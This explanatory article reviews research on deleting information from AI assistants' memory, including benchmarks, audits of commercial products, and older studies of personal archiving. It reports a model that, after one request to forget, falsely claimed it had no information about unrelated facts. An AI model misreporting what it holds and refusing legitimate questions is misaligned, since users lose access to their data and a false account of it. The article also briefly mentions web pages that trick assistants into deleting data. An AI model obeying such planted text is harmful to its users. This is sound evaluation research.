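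For the main test, Ohrimenko had a language model invent 100 people, each with ten first-person statements about things like their job, family and pets. The system under test received these statements as a user's messages, then a request to delete one of them, then four questions, one about the deleted fact and three about others. A second test used TOFU, a set of facts about fictional authors that other researchers had created to study unlearning. The system had to delete 40 facts about two authors on request and keep 400 about 20 others.

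The table shows how many questions gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could answer about the facts in the deletion requests, before and after those requests. A language model judged whether the answers were right.

| System, using gpt-5-nano | Invented people, before | Invented people, after | Fictional authors, before | Fictional authors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | 100% | 98.5% | 89% | 95% |
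| DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 37.5% |
| No memory at all | 1.7% | 1.7% | 35% | 35% |

With ordinary memory, asking the model to delete a fact made almost no difference. Its score on questions about the fictional authors went up. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the deletion requests repeated the facts, which placed them closer to the questions. With DeLLM, the model did about as badly as one that had never seen the facts.

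The 37.5% for the fictional authors is only one answer out of 40 above the 35% for a model with no memory. Ohrimenko checked by hand and found that the store no longer contained the answers, so the model was guessing. A right answer to a question used to test deletion therefore does not prove that the assistant kept the record.

The 98.5% figure comes from one simple system, whose instructions told the model to remove things from the conversation when the user asked. It doesn't measure how well the delete buttons in ChatGPT or Claude work, but it does show that telling a model to forget something is not enough when the model can still read it.

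DeLLM's selective context had a mixed effect on ordinary questions. On 100 conversations between pairs of people playing invented characters, DeLLM with gpt-5-nano answered 69% of questions correctly, compared with 76% when the model could read the whole conversation. On questions about the fictional authors, where there was much more to read, DeLLM scored 84% and ordinary memory 82%. With gpt-4.1-nano, the other small model in the tests, DeLLM scored 89% on the authors and ordinary memory 68%.

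Ohrimenko also compared DeLLM with a simpler method, which scores how close each message's meaning is to the deletion request, up to a maximum of 1, and deletes every message above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, tested on 20 of the invented people, the model could still answer about 80% of the questions about facts that were meant to be deleted. The model's own replies had repeated those facts in other words, and presumably scored too low to be deleted.

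Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduced this to 9%, but the model could then answer only 86% of the questions about facts it was supposed to keep, down from 100%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a threshold of 0.1, at which removing one fact left the model able to answer only 25.8% of the questions about the others. A developer also couldn't rely on one fixed threshold, because the same thresholds gave quite different results on the conversations between people playing characters.

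The tests make deletion look easier than it would be for Ruth. The models were small, and a stronger one might piece together more from what remained. Each message also contained only one fact, and each deletion request identified its message exactly. Ruth might type "forget the stuff about my health", and the message with her diagnosis also contains her manager's name and her working hours. DeLLM would delete the whole message. Ohrimenko suggests splitting messages into sentences before storing them, but the system would then also have to track how the sentences depend on one another.

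### What strict deletion destroys

The test of DeLLM could hardly have found collateral damage, and it found almost none. After the deletions, both models could still answer every question about the facts that the invented people wanted to keep. Those facts were in the user's own messages, and the arrows in the provenance graph lead only to the model's replies, so following them never deletes anything else the user wrote. Strict deletion does remove replies, but the questions did not depend on any particular reply.

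Replies are often what people want to keep. Suppose Ruth asked for a packing list for Lisbon, and the search passed five messages to the model, including the one about her epilepsy. The list covers clothes and plug adapters and doesn't mention her health. Under the strict definition it must still be deleted, because the model had her diagnosis in its context when it wrote the list.

The losses could add up even with selective context. DeLLM can pass five stored messages to the model for each reply, and half the stored messages are replies, so each message can contribute to up to 2.5 later replies on average, which can then contribute to others. The search selects messages by meaning, so most of the losses should stay within one subject, and deleting Ruth's diagnosis probably wouldn't affect her tax questions. But if she has discussed her health with the assistant for years, she might lose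 most of its advice on the subject.

Ohrimenko acknowledges that some applications could be less strict and suggests several ways to relax the rule. A system could remove only the replies that had the deleted message directly in their context, or follow the arrows for a fixed number of steps. In the example with a window of five messages, stopping after one step would have kept reply 8 and the location it contains. A system could also estimate how strongly each message influenced a reply and keep the replies that the deleted message influenced only a little. That would probably keep the packing list, but a wrong estimate would leave a trace of the diagnosis.

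The system could also keep the tainted messages but prevent the model from reading them. Ohrimenko counts this as deletion because the definition concerns what is available to the model. This would work well for the packing list, which Ruth could still open herself, but poorly for the diagnosis if she is worried about a thief or a leak, since the text would still exist.

Summaries are harder because each one combines many sources. If the system includes a description of Ruth in every context, every later reply depends on every conversation that went into the description. Deleting one old message could then remove nearly everything the assistant has written since. Ohrimenko proposes logging which messages went into a summary and, when the user deletes one, rewriting the summary from the rest. The system should also include summaries only where they are relevant, so that fewer replies depend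 on them.

Rebuilding works only if the other sources still exist. Suppose Ruth deleted an old chat about flights but kept the resulting note that she likes aisle seats. A summary rebuilt from her remaining chats would leave out this preference, which she had chosen to keep. The system could avoid this by also using the note as a source, but it would then have to check that the note contained nothing about her epilepsy. That is easy for a note about seats and much harder for a paragraph that combines a dozen conversations.

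Since no rule will suit every case, Ohrimenko proposes asking the user. Before deleting anything, DeLLM could show the messages that match the request and the replies that depend on them, and explain how it found each one. File systems already prompt for confirmation before deleting a file. Confirmation would also give some protection against malicious web pages that trick the assistant into deleting things. Ohrimenko leaves this to future work and has not tested it with users.

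Such a list would be useful to Ruth even before she deleted anything, because it would show her records she didn't know about. She could see that the packing list appeared only because the model had read her diagnosis before writing it, and decide to keep it. The list of records would not automatically include her questions about bus routes, since no arrow leads to something she typed herself. A looser search might find them, along with many messages unrelated to her epilepsy. A system that deletes without asking would delete those unrelated messages too, but here Ruth could untick them.

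## Experiments: whether deleted information can be recovered

Ruth can't confirm a deletion just by asking the assistant about her health. Researchers can test deletion better by putting a secret they chose into an assistant's memory, deleting it, and looking for it.

Four studies from 2026 tested whether deleted information can be recovered. They used invented users to test research systems and software for developers, and they differed in what they counted as a successful deletion.

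### Told and then deleted, or never told

A right answer about a deleted fact can be a guess, as some were in Ohrimenko's tests. To rule this out, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, compared pairs of assistants. They gave one assistant in each pair a secret, which was a made-up code, and gave the other a neutral message in its place. Both systems then added a summary to their memory. The researchers deleted the original message from each and asked both assistants for the code. Their measure is the difference between the shares of codes recovered:

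ΔRec = Rec(told, then deleted) − Rec(never told)

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and two sets of 200 invented users. Asking one plain question recovered 68% of the deleted codes in one set and 64% in the other. Assistants that had never received a code produced none.

It is unsurprising that the model recovered some deleted codes, because the "summary" was a word-for-word copy of all the stored messages. Deleting a message left the summary unchanged, and the model could still read it. The two-thirds figure averages two very different results. For a quarter of the users, the code was split across separate messages, and the model never recovered it. For the rest, it recovered 91% of the codes in one set and 85% in the other. When the system stored only individual messages and no summary, the model recovered none.

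Another of the researchers' tests is more useful, because real summaries reword and shorten things. In this test, the complete code appeared nowhere in memory, so searching for it would have found nothing to delete. Its three parts (a region, a word and a number) were in separate, labelled records, and the model had the rule for joining them. Three small models, Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3, recovered the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the set of users.

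The researchers then left out the number. No model could give the complete code any more, so the secret was gone by the study's main measure, but 66% to 100% of the replies still contained the region. Similarly, an assistant might be unable to name Ruth's condition but still reveal that she sees a neurologist.

The researchers recovered no codes in any of their tests once the system had removed every summary that drew on the deleted message or rebuilt it from the remaining messages. The system could find those summaries because it had logged which messages went into each one. DeLLM's provenance graph works on the same principle, and both depend on a complete log. Saleh and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound, because their own software wrote every summary and recorded every source.

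They also tested what happens when the system saves a recovered code again. In one set of 76 recovered codes, Qwen repeated 64 in a new conversation when the system had not saved them again, and all 76 when it had. Saving made no consistent difference with the other two models. This is a risk for anyone who checks a deletion by asking the assistant. If Ruth asks what it knows about her health and it answers "epilepsy", that reply is a new record of her diagnosis, and she has to delete that conversation too.

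### What stays in a summary

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of summaries written by a language model. The researchers took chat histories from LongMemEval and inserted codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" into the user's messages. The system stored the full messages, a list of key personal facts, or one sentence per conversation. The researchers then compared several ways of deleting a code.

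Their forgetting residue score is the share of codes that the model still repeats exactly after the deletion. They calculate it separately for the original text and the summaries, and report the worse score. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

| What the system did | Residue, storing full messages | Residue, storing key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted nothing | 79% | 21% |
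| Removed the code from the original text only | 0% | 21% |
| Removed it from the original text and rewrote the summaries | 0% | 0% |
| Removed it from the original text and the summaries | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced it everywhere with a "redacted" marker | 0% | 0% |

Cleaning the original text did not remove the copies in the summaries. The result with GPT-4o-mini was almost the same, with 22% of the codes left. All the methods that also dealt with the summaries worked equally well.

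The 21% figure probably understates the problem. It is low because the summaries had dropped most of the codes before anyone tried to delete them. In a larger test on 500 histories, storing key facts in place of full messages cut the share of codes that the researchers could extract from Gemma from 73% to 29%. Summaries tend to leave out meaningless strings but keep facts such as a diagnosis. Consistent with this, as the summaries got shorter, Gemma's recall of exact strings fell from about 40% to 32%, but its recall of facts that could be reworded hardly changed. Ruth's epilepsy would therefore probably survive in well over a fifth of summaries.

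The success of the redaction marker may not carry over to ordinary facts either. A model can't guess a random code from the words around it, but it could easily fill in the gap in "Ruth has [redacted], and lost sleep can trigger seizures". The researchers also counted only exact matches, so they would have missed a paraphrase. The deletion test covered 50 histories, few enough that a method with a 6% failure rate could have shown no failures by chance.

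### Asking in plain language

Both of those studies ran the deletion software directly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems act when a user types a request to forget something. Its benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 long conversations with invented users, who make 135 requests of six types.

| Type of request | Number | What one user wanted forgotten |
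|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user had lived at an address, which the user never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| A replacement | 21 | Old tastes in restaurants, now replaced by Italian |

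A system that never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it. Each conversation therefore has an otherwise identical control version in which small talk replaces the request to forget and the assistant's confirmation. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can state that fact after the control conversation. These controls serve a different purpose from those in AfterDeleteBench, which rule out lucky guesses.

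To pass a request, a system must know the fact in the control version and report it as unavailable after the request. It must not reveal the fact under indirect or manipulative questioning, but must still be able to learn a new fact of the same kind and answer three questions about things the user did not ask it to forget. The researchers tested six memory systems and a model that had the whole transcript in its context window. Most systems passed none of the 135 requests, and the best, LangMem using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed two (1.5%).

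This is partly because the test is strict. Each request comes with about 12 questions on average, plus the three about other facts. A system that answered each question correctly 90% of the time would pass only about a fifth of the requests (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21), if its mistakes were independent. The separate scores are more informative, but they are also poor. The table shows a selection of them.

| System and model | Target facts known in the control | Target facts forgotten on request | Other facts still available | Requests passed |
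|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 0.7% |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 1.5% |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 0% |
| A-MEM, GPT-5.6-Luna | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Mem0, GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 0% |

Most requests to forget fail because they don't change what is already stored. The researchers sent each request as an ordinary message, so the system had to detect that it should delete something. The simplest system stores every message and searches by meaning, so it stored the request too. SimpleMem turns each batch of messages into notes once and never edits those notes. LightMem revises its entries, but only in a separate process that does not run during the conversation. A-MEM can overwrite an old note but can't delete one.

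Mem0 compares new messages with similar memories and can delete the ones it finds, but it rarely did. When it failed, it usually stated the fact in full. LangMem can also delete memories during a conversation, but only because the researchers turned on a feature that is off by default. Even then, it can delete only the notes its search retrieves at that moment, and finding the right ones gets harder as the store grows. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem forgot 66.7% of the target facts in the shortest fifth of the conversations and 21.9% in the longest fifth.

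*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares thirteen memory set-ups on 1,385 cases and concludes that the kinds of forgetting failure depend on where the language model is placed in the system. A model that only helps with retrieval can't carry out a deletion, even if it interprets the request correctly.

In BEMULA's scripts, the assistant confirms every request, so users could not tell from the confirmation whether anything had changed.

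Replacing a fact looks much easier than deleting one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in the store, and no system scored above 30.5% for withholding it when asked about it indirectly. If Ruth tells her assistant that she now works days, it may well use her new hours but still have a record of why she gave up nights.

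BEMULA has limits of its own. One set of programs generated all the conversations, and only 13 requests concern inferences. A language model graded the answers, although it agreed with a human on 98 of 100. The experiments also did not test delete buttons.

### Removing too much

The questions about other facts were included to detect over-deletion, which did occur. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted a user's street address, which no request had mentioned. A system gets credit for keeping a fact only if it also had the fact in the control version, so LangMem's score of 20% partly reflects how little it stored with this model. With DeepSeek, it stored far more and kept 74%.

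The model with the whole transcript could not delete anything, but it scored only 46% with DeepSeek. In 66 of its 81 failures, it replied that it didn't have the information. One request to forget something had made it refuse questions about other things too. To the user, this looks the same as over-deletion, because she can't get at the facts she wanted to keep. It is arguably worse, since the fact she wanted to delete is still in the transcript.

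Strict deletion from a provenance log can also erase a large share of the system's memories. Lin and colleagues report results for LinEra, which uses encryption to make a deleted message and everything derived from it unreadable. In ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions at a time, but only 3.8% when it had written memories from four messages at a time. The system's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 in the first case and from 31.8 to 30.7 in the second. Developers who want precise deletion therefore have to plan for it when deciding how the system writes its memories.

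### Secrets that other records imply

Ordinary messages can reveal a secret even if none of them states it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *MEMCUT*. (Cheng Zhang's group is not the one that interviewed chatbot users in China.) They planned 15 fictional conversations about work, family and friends, containing 456 secrets in total. Each conversation covers one to three months, and the average length is 2,893 messages.

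For each secret, the researchers marked the messages that state it (disclosures) and the messages that support it without stating it (evidence). They also listed every sufficient set, which is a combination of evidence messages just large enough for someone to work out the secret. A typical secret has eight evidence messages and about sixteen sufficient sets, because the same message can belong to several sets.

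Let D be the disclosures, 𝒮 the collection of sufficient sets, and X the messages that the system deletes. The system has forgotten the secret if:

D ⊆ X  and  X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

In words, it has to delete every disclosure and at least one message from every sufficient set. Suppose Ruth has deleted the message that states her diagnosis, but three others, A, B and C, remain. In A she says a doctor has told her not to drive for a year. In B she names her tablets and asks about their side effects. In C she asks whether a bad night could set off "another one". If A and B together reveal her epilepsy, and so do B and C, then deleting B is enough, but deleting only A would leave B and C, which still reveal it.

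In one of the benchmark's examples, a user wants the assistant to forget that the company has hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. This follows from four facts: the company hired the firm, Nina owns the firm, Nina is married to Ravi, and Ravi is the finance chief. Two messages support each fact (one message supports two of the facts), so the system has to delete both messages for at least one fact.

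A search for the 20 messages most similar to the request found only two of the seven evidence messages. They supported different links, so after the system deleted both, every link still had another message supporting it. Many irrelevant messages ranked higher, such as a booking at a hotel that shared the firm's name. Two messages pointed to the marriage, one about a dinner the couple was hosting and one about a table for their anniversary. Neither has any obvious connection with hiring a firm, and the system found and deleted both only when the search returned 50 messages.

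The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. After each deletion they asked a multiple-choice question about the secret, which the model could decline to answer. They measured two things:

- Native recovery is the share of secrets that the model gets right using the memory system's own search.
- Residual recovery is the share that the same model gets right when the researchers hand it every surviving record that came from a disclosure or from the evidence.

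The hidden-risk share is the part of residual recovery that the system's own search does not reveal:

hidden-risk share = (residual − native) / residual

The table gives the results for a system that stores each message separately, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| What the system deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Hidden-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| The disclosures | 59.9% | 98.2% | 39.1% |
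| The disclosures and the 10 messages most similar to the request | 22.6% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| The disclosures and 10 messages that the model chose from the top 20 | 10.3% | 44.3% | 76.7% |

In the last row, the model gave the correct answer for about 47 of the 456 secrets (10.3%) when it used the system's own search, and for about 202 (44.3%) when the researchers gave it the surviving records. The hidden-risk share is (44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3, or 76.7%. A user who tested the deletion by asking questions would have missed about three-quarters of the secrets that were still recoverable.

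The number of hidden secrets fell from about 175 after deleting the disclosures to about 155 in the last row. Their share, in the last column, rose because the total number of recoverable secrets fell much faster, so the rise doesn't mean that careful deletion hides more secrets.

Across designs and models, the most careful method still left between 39% and 76% of the secrets recoverable. This is mainly because a system finds the messages to delete with the same kind of search it uses to answer questions, and that search misses some relevant messages. The top 20 results contained only about half of the evidence for a typical secret.

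Deleting more of the messages that the search finds hardly reduces how many secrets can be recovered. In a test on 144 of the secrets, deleting 10 of the top 20 messages left 52.1% recoverable, and deleting all 20 left 50.7%. Deleting all 20 also raised the average number of deleted messages that were not evidence from 5.5 to 15.5. Choosing 10 messages from the top 60 worked better, leaving 39.6% recoverable and deleting an average of 4.5 messages that were not evidence. To forget one thing, a system should therefore consider many search results but delete only a few of them.

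These figures don't estimate how often someone could recover a real user's deleted secret. Every secret in MemCut leaves clues behind because the researchers wrote them in. Residual recovery is also easier than a thief's task, since the model receives exactly the right records and four possible answers. A stranger in Ruth's account would have to find messages A, B and C among thousands, while her sister, who knows that Ruth has stopped driving, might need only B.

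### When the assistant no longer answers

MemCut's figures show that an assistant's failure to answer is very weak evidence that a secret can't be recovered. In the last row of the table, the model did not give the right answer for about 409 of the 456 secrets, but at least 155 of those 409 (38%) were still recoverable. After the deletion, 56% of all the secrets could not be recovered, compared with at most 62% of those the model failed to answer correctly.

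In the simplest deletion, the system deleted only the disclosures. The model could then no longer answer questions about 183 secrets, but at least 175 of these (96%) were still recoverable, so a failure to answer was an even less reliable sign that a secret was gone. Of all the tests, this one is closest to what Ruth would do if she deleted the chat about her diagnosis and then asked the assistant about her health.

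An assistant can fail to report a fact for reasons other than a failed search. In BEMULA, the model that was given the whole transcript still replied that it had no information. Saleh and colleagues found that automated tests can also miss facts that an assistant does report. Under one set of instructions, their software scored Mistral and Phi-3 at zero because it did not check the part of the reply where the models had put their answers. When the researchers read one set of 104 replies from each model, they found the deleted codes in 77 of Mistral's and 78 of Phi-3's. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have passed both models.

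The four studies would also disagree about whether a given deletion had worked.

| Study | The system has forgotten a secret if | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | Questions do not recover the exact code | Parts of the secret that survive |
| Chen and colleagues | The exact code does not appear in replies | The same fact in other words |
| Xie and colleagues | The assistant does not reveal the fact, even under indirect questioning, and still works normally otherwise | Records that none of the questions brings out |
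| Zhang and colleagues | No disclosure and no sufficient set of evidence remains | Combinations of evidence that the researchers did not list |

Suppose Ruth deletes her epilepsy diagnosis, but a note remains saying that she arranges her work around her seizures. An exact search for "epilepsy" would find nothing, so the deletion would count as a success by that test, but it is a failure under MemCut's definition.

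Lin and colleagues propose a definition that makes such differences explicit. A claim of "verified forgetting" must specify which stores it covers, what access the person looking for the information has, and which questions that person may ask. The probability that one of those questions exposes the deleted information must be no higher than a stated limit, ε. Under this definition, both figures for how much was left are correct, 10.3% for somebody who can only talk to the assistant and 44.3% for somebody who can read the surviving records. When a company tells Ruth that something is gone, it should say which kind of access it is assuming.

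An even stricter test is whether the memory is indistinguishable from one that never held the information. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, applied this test to a version of Gemma 3 that stores past exchanges as numbers in the model's working memory. The model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers when the numbers for an exchange were deleted than when it was told to forget the exchange. But a statistical attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced the numbers stored after it. Someone who already suspected what Ruth had deleted might be able to use such a difference to confirm it.

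### Products and backups

None of the four main studies looked inside ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. They used research systems or developer software such as Mem0, mostly with small or inexpensive models. Commercial products may delete information more reliably, since their delete buttons act directly on the memory store. But they also hold more kinds of record, and their developers have not published how these depend on one another, so they may be less reliable.

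*FORGETMENOT* (November 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, reports that all of them leaked some personal information even after complete deletion, although deletion reduced the leaks. In one set of tests, the leak rate after deletion was 18.1% for Replika, a companion chatbot, 14.5% for ChatGPT, 4.9% for Gemini, 3.1% for Claude and 2.2% for Copilot. In another set, ChatGPT's rate was 26.7%. The deleted information that ChatGPT leaked included health histories and experiences of harassment.

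When an assistant's answer includes a deleted fact, an outside audit can't show where the fact came from. The company's 30-day deletion period may not have ended, the system may have missed a copy, or the model may have inferred the fact from the remaining data. Each cause would need a different fix, and only the company could tell which one was responsible.

Questioning the assistant would also fail to reveal some copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out that a deleted row can remain in the unused pages of a database file, that search indexes may only mark an entry as deleted, and that backups keep everything. Its code review of Mem0, version 2.2.1, found that the software writes the old text into a history table when it deletes a memory. An assistant using this software could pass every test in this section while the sentence Ruth deleted was still in the database, where an employee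 or a hacker could read it.

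## Keeping over years: accumulation, neglect and moving between assistants

Ruth had a reason to delete her diagnosis, but most of what she has typed, such as a question about plug adapters or the third draft of a complaint to her landlord, stays because she has no reason to think about it again. At three chats a day, she would have nearly 5,500 after five years. Researchers of personal archiving have studied how people live with collections like this, though mostly collections of files, photographs and email.

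### Keeping by neglect

In *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving, Part 1* (2008), Catherine Marshall, then at Microsoft Research, drew on five studies of people who had built up a lot of digital material, from home users to computer scientists. She describes how people keep most physical things by "benign neglect". They might put photographs in a shoebox, forget them for twenty years, and find them more or less intact. Digital files need more care, because discs fail and accounts lapse. The people in the studies knew this, and some had already lost baby pictures or important documents, but few backed up their files regularly.

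*The Long Term Fate of Our Digital Belongings* (Marshall, Bly and Brun-Cottan, 2007), a preliminary field study, found experienced home users accumulating more and more digital belongings. They made copies, but usually for some purpose other than safekeeping. One woman kept her work in ten kinds of place, including a broken Mac that held her novel, a hard drive in a friend's computer, and at least three email accounts. Her favourite photographs from a single shoot were in at least six file systems under at least four names, because she had edited them, published them and sent them to men she was dating.

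Having many copies gave people a false sense of security. *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving Part 2* (Marshall, 2008) describes some people who don't back up the photographs on their computer because there are copies on a sharing site, and don't worry about the site because the originals are on the computer. Copies then disappear one at a time until none is left, and the owner finds out only when she looks for one. In an earlier survey that Marshall cites, about two-thirds of reported losses happened because a service had closed, an account had lapsed, or an internet provider had a policy or practice the customer didn't know about.

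These studies can't show how common each habit is, because Marshall chose people with large collections. But people whose livelihoods depend on their files behave similarly. Becker and Nogues (2012) surveyed 110 writers for *Saving-Over, Over-Saving, and the Future Mess of Writers’ Digital Archives* and found that most neglected archiving and had poorly managed files scattered over many places.

Ruth is just as unlikely to remember what she has. She will probably lose what is on old discs she forgets about, but the company goes on storing her old chats even if she forgets them, and the assistant can go on using them.

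### The case against recording everything

In the 2000s, some computer scientists hoped to make up for human forgetting by recording as much of life as possible, an idea known as lifelogging. The records would include documents, phone calls, photographs, location and heart rate. In 2010 Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker reviewed the evidence and found little sign that such records were of much use to the people who kept them.

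Few people had used systems that tried to capture everything, and many of those few had a stake in the technology. One device, the SenseCam, hung around the wearer's neck and took a picture when it detected movement or a change in light. Its pictures helped people remember their days, but after three months the benefit had fallen sharply. In another study, people with large collections of digital mementoes chose the objects in their homes that mattered most to their memories, and fewer than 2% of their choices were digital. Lecture recordings did not significantly improve students' grades.

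Sellen and Whittaker doubted that poor search tools explained why people ignored their archives, because systems for recording meetings had sophisticated search tools and still got little use. Whittaker and another colleague had also found that people did not consult even a complete and accurate record if they thought they could remember without it.

The exceptions had a narrower purpose. Filochat, a system that linked a recording of a meeting to the user's handwritten notes, beat pen and paper in laboratory tests and in a trial at Hewlett-Packard in the early 1990s. Sellen and Whittaker concluded that designers should target particular weaknesses of human memory. For instance, people have more trouble remembering what they meant to do than what they have done, so a reminder at the right moment may help more than a year of recordings.

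Most of this evidence is about whether people open their archives. An assistant searches its store without Ruth having to, which removes much of the effort that put people off. The tests of ReFind described earlier suggest that a full set of old chats can be very useful once software does the reading, so Sellen and Whittaker's doubts about usefulness apply less to assistants than to lifelogs. Their other objection, that people sometimes want to forget, is stronger for assistants because an assistant may bring up an embarrassing chat unasked, while an embarrassing video does little harm if nobody watches it.

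### Why people seldom delete

People clear out files in bursts. One of Marshall's participants said he waited until his computer desktop became "unnavigable", then threw some files away, filed others and put the rest in "miscellaneous nooks and corners, never to be seen again". Marshall repeatedly saw this kind of clean-up, in which people quickly and almost symbolically deleted a few files and rarely went further than the mess in front of them. Researchers who questioned and interviewed 51 office workers also found that the workers deleted information less readily than they organised it in other ways.

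The main obstacle to deleting files is having to decide which ones to keep. In the account Ofer Bergman and Ruth Beyth-Marom developed with Rafi Nachmias, an unneeded file gets in the way of the ones its owner wants, but if she deletes it, she may need it later. To choose well, she has to look at each file and predict whether she will need it. Marshall thinks this mental effort is what makes cleaning out a disk, or a wardrobe, so unpleasant.

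A little arithmetic shows why leaving everything alone can be reasonable. Let *s* be the share of items worth deleting, B the benefit of deleting one of them, and *c* the cost of looking at an item and deciding. Going through the whole collection is worthwhile only if:

sB > c

Suppose one chat in 500 contains something as sensitive as Ruth's diagnosis, deleting it is worth 40 units to her, and checking each chat takes effort equivalent to 0.1 units. The average benefit is 40/500, or 0.08 units a chat, so she is better off not starting, even though deleting the sensitive chat is worth 400 times the effort of checking it. A search for "seizures" raises *s*. If one in five of the results is worth deleting, each check brings an average benefit of 8 units.

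Predictions about what will be worth keeping also go wrong. Marshall's example is an ordinary photograph that becomes precious when the person in it dies, or unbearable after a painful divorce. She found that people wanted to be able to delete things even if they seldom did it well, and she doubted that they would trust an archive that kept everything. This suggests that an assistant needs a working delete button even if people rarely use it.

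### Demotion

Bergman and Beyth-Marom proposed a way to avoid the choice. Their user-subjective approach starts from the fact that the person who stores a file is usually the one who will look for it, so the software can use things that only she knows, such as which project the file belongs to, how important it is to her, and what else she was working on at the time. The software should make important files easy to see and "demote" unimportant ones, making them less visible but leaving them in their folders.

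People already do something similar with computer files. In a study of 84 computer users that combined questionnaires, interviews and pictures of their screens, participants moved unimportant files into a subfolder with a name like "old". This reduces clutter in the main folder, but the owner then has to open the subfolder to see those files.

Bergman, Tucker and colleagues (2009), in *It's Not That Important*, tested a simpler method. They built GrayArea, a prototype that let users drag files they considered unimportant into a grey strip at the bottom of the same folder. The researchers asked 96 people to clean two folders of their own files, with and without GrayArea. GrayArea reduced clutter by 13%, and 81% of the participants found demoting a file this way easier than deleting it. Most said they would use the feature if their operating system had it.

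The 13% is a modest gain, and it came from people the researchers had told to tidy up. Since people seldom do that unprompted, the benefit in everyday use might be smaller. The 81% makes more sense given how easily a mistaken demotion can be fixed. If Ruth demotes a file she later needs, she only has to scroll down to find it, whereas she may have to recreate a file she deleted. She can therefore decide to demote a file in a second or two without being sure.

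### Demoting a memory

ChatGPT's nearest equivalent is "Don't mention this again", which works well for something merely irrelevant. If Ruth is bored with hearing about a marathon she has given up on, she can press the button without wondering whether she will take up running again.

But demoting her diagnosis would help little. In the earlier example, keeping it had a downside of 40 units, and 39 of those came from the risk of a leak, which demotion doesn't reduce. Demotion can remove at most the remaining 1 unit, which covers clutter and everything else.

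Files at the bottom of a folder aren't perfectly safe either. A relative who shares Ruth's computer could scroll down and find the letter from her neurologist. The GrayArea experiment avoided this problem because its participants were demoting unimportant files, which do no harm if they stay. Whether on a disk or in an assistant, demotion suits useless information but gives little protection to dangerous information. It is also harder in an assistant, because the software has to keep leaving the suppressed detail out, whereas a demoted file does nothing until someone opens it.

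ChatGPT also has locked chats, which come closer to demoting a whole conversation. OpenAI says that while a chat is locked, new messages in it do not personalise ordinary chats. But locking does not remove what ChatGPT has already remembered from the conversation, and if the user permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT may use all of it for memory again. Ruth would have had to lock the chat before typing her diagnosis, when she didn't yet know she would want to hide it.

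### Facts that age

Old entries also become wrong. OpenAI's dreaming system can turn a trip planned for July into a past trip once July is over, because it needs only the date to make that change. Other entries can't be updated from the date alone. Suppose Ruth's doctor told her not to drive for a year. When the year ends, the software can tell that the period is over, but whether she may drive depends on what has happened since. If she hasn't told the assistant, the most accurate entry would give the original advice and its date, and the assistant could ask her before planning a road trip.

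It is harder to tell when something that is still true has stopped mattering. Marshall warned that software might confuse an item whose value has fallen with one that its owner has neglected. For example, an assistant might halve an entry's priority for every six months in which the user doesn't mention it. Two years after her last seizure, Ruth's epilepsy would then have a sixteenth of its original priority and might rank below a recipe she asked about last week. She stopped talking about it because her tablets work, but it still matters whenever she asks about a new medicine.

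ChatGPT users have complained about this. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one participant asked OpenAI to preserve "dormant but still important facts". They worried that notes on medicines, follow-up dates and safety precautions might be reduced to a statement that the user has insomnia and takes sleeping pills. Several people wanted to be able to pin entries so that the system could not rewrite them. Pinning is the opposite of demotion, but both make sense because Ruth knows which facts matter and the software can only predict this.

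The software could guess better if it used more than how recently a subject came up. Marshall suggests using an item's source, what its owner has done with it, and where she has put or sent it. An entry that Ruth requested and later corrected is probably worth keeping, even if she hasn't mentioned it since. An entry that the assistant wrote after one remark, and that she has never touched, could fade sooner.

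People used to have to choose what to keep, if only because their disks filled up. OpenAI sets no separate limit on the chat history that ChatGPT can draw on, so Ruth may never have to clear anything out. On some plans, software automatically ranks the entries in the older list of saved memories.

Google's default of deleting Gemini chats after 18 months is cruder but needs no decisions. It would eventually delete the chat in which Ruth disclosed her diagnosis, even if she never thought about it again. It would also delete the email about night shifts, which she would still have found after a year, when she wanted it, but not after two. Saved notes can outlast the chats they came from, so the note she has forgotten may remain after the email she wants is gone.

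### Moving to another assistant

Marshall found that knowledgeable computer users often archived their files by copying the whole documents folder to each new machine. Some put the old files in a folder named something like "My Old Documents". This takes little effort, but it copies all the worthless files too. People who change assistants can now do the same with their chats, or move only a list of what the old assistant remembers.

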